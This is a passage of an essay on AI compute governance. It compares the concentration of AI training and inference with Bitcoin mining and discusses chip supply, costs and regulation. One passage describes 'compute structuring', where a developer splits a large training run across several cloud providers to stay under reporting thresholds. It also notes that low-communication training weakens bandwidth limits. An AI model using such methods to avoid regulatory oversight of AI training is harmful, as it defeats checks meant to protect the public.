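Large companies already split training runs across several data centres. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between sites. Their main reason is electricity. The largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts by mid-2025, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to find in one location. The United States has many unused fibre-optic cables that companies could use to link their sites. An inspector would then have more buildings to visit, but the same few companies would own them.

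Decentralised training could bring in new participants, but the runs so far have been much smaller. By July 2025 two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had each trained models with around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run, the GPUs synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Sending two bytes per parameter each time averages about 70 megabits a second for each copy of the model.

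These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. The start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible, so the gap is not a good measure of how much the slow connections reduced efficiency. Prime Intellect later used decentralised training to try to improve an existing model's reasoning, but the resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have done worse than the original. Kryś and colleagues say the cause could be a more general problem with this kind of reasoning training.

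*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, still cited the figure of 10 billion parameters in April 2026. Larger runs may well have followed, since the start-ups were aiming to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of 2025. But a lack of money is likely to limit the start-ups. The best-known companies in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, while Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about 60 times as much.

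Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware without much money, but far less than OpenAI uses. Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers to medical research, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first group of computers to exceed 10^18 operations a second. An H100 is rated at about 10^15, so that milestone equals roughly 1,000 H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million in December 2025. The Folding@home and H100 figures count different kinds of arithmetic, and AI is a different workload, but neither difference is likely to account for a gap of more than a thousandfold.

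Kryś and colleagues have another reason to expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead. If a start-up finds a better way to train across slow connections, the hyperscalers can adopt it and use it on more chips. Low-communication training therefore makes AI less dependent on single large sites, but so far it has done little to reduce AI's reliance on large companies.

### Running a finished model

Inference resembles mining more closely than training does because requests from different users don't depend on one another. A company can answer some in Texas and others in Norway without either site waiting for the other. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps only a few dozen chips, while training the model takes tens of thousands.

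The evidence they collected suggests that inference also used most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's cloud division said inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work, and Google said inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. By contrast, most of the computing at Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, goes to research and development, according to its 2026 prospectus.

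Because requests are independent of each other, inference tends to be less concentrated than training, but it is probably more concentrated than mining. A mining machine contains nothing secret, so its owner can put it in any building with electricity. A laboratory that runs its model on another company's chips has to put the model's parameters there, and a thief who copies them gets a product that was very expensive to train. Laboratories therefore have a reason to use a few hosts they trust.

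This doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Many small operators could run these, much as many miners run the same hash function. Serving thousands of users still takes many specialised chips, though, and Kryś and colleagues point out that regulators could intervene there. They add that start-ups are working on decentralised inference, which would make intervention much harder.

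### Changing models and falling costs

AI models keep changing, so a custom AI chip has to remain programmable. This limits its advantage over GPUs, which remain a viable option that any company can buy. AI chip design is therefore less prone to concentration than mining chip design.

As AI models change, however, a designer has to adapt its software and release new chips frequently, as Google does with its TPUs. Large companies can spread this work over more chips. General-purpose chips don't guarantee many suppliers either, since Nvidia has more than half of the market with its general-purpose chips.

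Another difference is that old capabilities keep their value in AI. The first Avalon machine earned more than $200 a day when it arrived in January 2013, but would have earned less than a fifth of a cent a day in late November 2026, because everyone else's machines improved. A model as good as GPT-4 can still do everything GPT-4 could do in 2023, and training one gets cheaper every year.

Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. If both trends continued for four years, a frontier run would use 256 times as much computing. The price of each unit would fall by a factor of about 3.4, so the computing for the run would cost about 75 times as much.

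By one estimate, renting enough chips to train GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million at early 2024 prices. Four years later, the same run would cost about $29 million, or less with better algorithms, while a run at the frontier would cost about $7.5 billion.

So fewer companies can afford to compete at the frontier, while a growing number can reach any fixed level below it. Which trend matters to a regulator depends on where the risk comes from. If the worst risks come from whichever model is the most capable, a few companies will be responsible for them. If a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, is dangerous in itself, more and more companies will be able to build models that have it. Bitcoin doesn't have this second problem, because an attacker always has to compete with the network's current hash rate.

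### A fixed prize and a growing market

Miners divide a fixed number of coins, but AI companies can increase their total revenue by finding new customers and uses. Arnosti and Weinberg's model of mining suggests that a growing market can leave less room for small companies.

In the earlier example, miners with costs of $4, $5 and $6 per unit had 46.7%, 33.3% and 20% of a fixed prize. Suppose instead that total revenue grows with the square root of total computing power, so that doubling the computing power raises revenue by 41%. If c\* is again what each unit earns, the formula becomes

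*share of company i = 2 × max(1 − cᵢ ÷ c\*, 0)*

The shares now add up to 100% when c\* is $6. The $4 company has 66.7%, the $5 company has 33.3%, and the $6 company has nothing. The HHI rises from about 3,690 to 5,560.

In a growing market, some of a new unit's income comes from new customers instead of existing units, so the $4 company has less reason to stop growing. Its expansion also keeps the price too low for the $6 company to profit.

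The example assumes that all companies sell the same thing and can grow without limit. Real AI models differ, so a company with higher costs can keep customers who prefer its product. Shortages of power and chips also limit growth, as power limits do in Capponi and colleagues' model of mining, and this leaves customers for other companies. CoreWeave and IREN both became significant owners of AI chips during such a shortage. Even so, the hyperscalers' combined share rose during 2024 and 2025, so rapid growth has not yet made ownership less concentrated.

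The reason for mining pools doesn't apply to AI. Small miners join pools because they could otherwise wait 89 years for a reward. AI customers pay for the work they request, so a small provider with a few regular customers can have a steady income without joining a larger organisation.

AI laboratories have a reason to be large that miners lack, because they must train a model before they can sell access to it. If a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $10 billion, training takes 10% of the revenue. For a rival that spends as much on an equally good model but sells only $2 billion, training takes half. That difference is far greater than the few percent per machine that separated Bitmain from a smaller chip maker. Training costs therefore push AI laboratories towards more concentration, while the absence of a lottery pushes them towards less.

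### Who can buy the chips

Bitmain sold machines to almost anyone who could pay, since a rival miner it turned away could have bought from another maker. AI chip designers have been more selective. Xie and colleagues note that Google used its first TPU only internally and began offering the second generation as a cloud service in 2017. TPUs did not start appearing in other large companies' data centres until 2026.

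The argument for selling also applies to Google, as long as its competitors can buy GPUs from Nvidia. It is weaker when GPUs are scarce, because Google can then hold back a competitor that can't get chips elsewhere by keeping its TPUs, and may gain more from that than from selling them. When designers keep their chips, ownership in AI becomes more concentrated, especially during a shortage. The effect has been modest so far, since custom chips added at most nine percentage points to the hyperscalers' share.

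Governments also restrict who can buy AI chips. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which concentrates AI computing in countries that can buy them freely. Over time, the restrictions could make the supply of chips less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues warn that the restrictions give China a stronger incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, though this would be extremely difficult.

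### Concentration in writing on compute governance

Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating AI through computing power on four points: large AI data centres are hard to hide, the owner of a chip can stop others from using it, chips are easy to count, and only a few companies can make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, relies on almost the same points, but raises the question of how many existing chips a government could not quickly find and monitor.

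Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium at length. Enriching uranium and training a model both require expensive equipment, and both can lead to peaceful or dangerous products. Inspectors keep records of nuclear material from the mine to its disposal, and governments could keep similar records of AI chips. In some respects, chip supply is even more concentrated than nuclear supply. Each of the dual-use goods covered by one international nuclear agreement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one.

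They also explain where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. Someone who steals a trained model can skip the training, but someone who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still needs the uranium.

Mining gives better evidence than uranium of how private companies that run chips for profit respond to a ban. After China banned mining, much of Bitcoin's hash rate moved abroad within months. Sastry and colleagues leave open which rules would drive AI work to less strict countries. Companies could move AI inference similarly if they found chips and power elsewhere, but large training runs would be harder to relocate because they need so many connected chips.

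Kryś and colleagues liken fully decentralised training, which nobody had achieved by mid-2025, to the design of blockchains such as Ethereum, and worry that such a network would have no off switch. Bitcoin's history gives some reason to doubt that a training network would stay decentralised. Anyone can join Bitcoin without permission, yet a few pools soon directed most of the computing power. A training network that paid for each piece of work would avoid the lottery-like rewards that led miners to form pools. But it would need a way to check the work, which is far harder than checking a hash, and participants might come to rely on a few trusted checkers.

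A more immediate problem is what they call compute structuring. If a rule required cloud companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a developer could divide a run of 2 × 10^26 equally among four companies, so that each saw only half the reportable amount. The companies would have to share information to notice, just as outsiders had to compare block templates to discover that several mining pools were probably using the same one.

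Low-communication methods make this easier. They also weaken one of the technical controls that Sastry and colleagues discuss, a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A limit of 10 gigabits a second would prevent the two sites in the earlier example from synchronising after every step, but not from using a method that needs 500 times less communication.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers Mueller's the strongest sceptical view. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling computers in general, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. The review also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

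Mueller's objection is much stronger if ordinary computers can train frontier models. Sastry and colleagues want to regulate only chips made for AI data centres, which they estimate made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. As long as frontier training needs these chips, a government can leave nearly all other computers unregulated. Sastry and colleagues accept that linking large numbers of gaming GPUs could eventually change this.

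They also see concentration as a danger, because a government that controlled access to AI chips could use that power to suppress dissent or favour particular companies. One of their more speculative proposals is a chip that stops working unless a regulator periodically renews its licence, and they warn that an attacker could take over such a mechanism. Antbleed, the flaw found in Bitmain's machines in 2017, created a similar risk.
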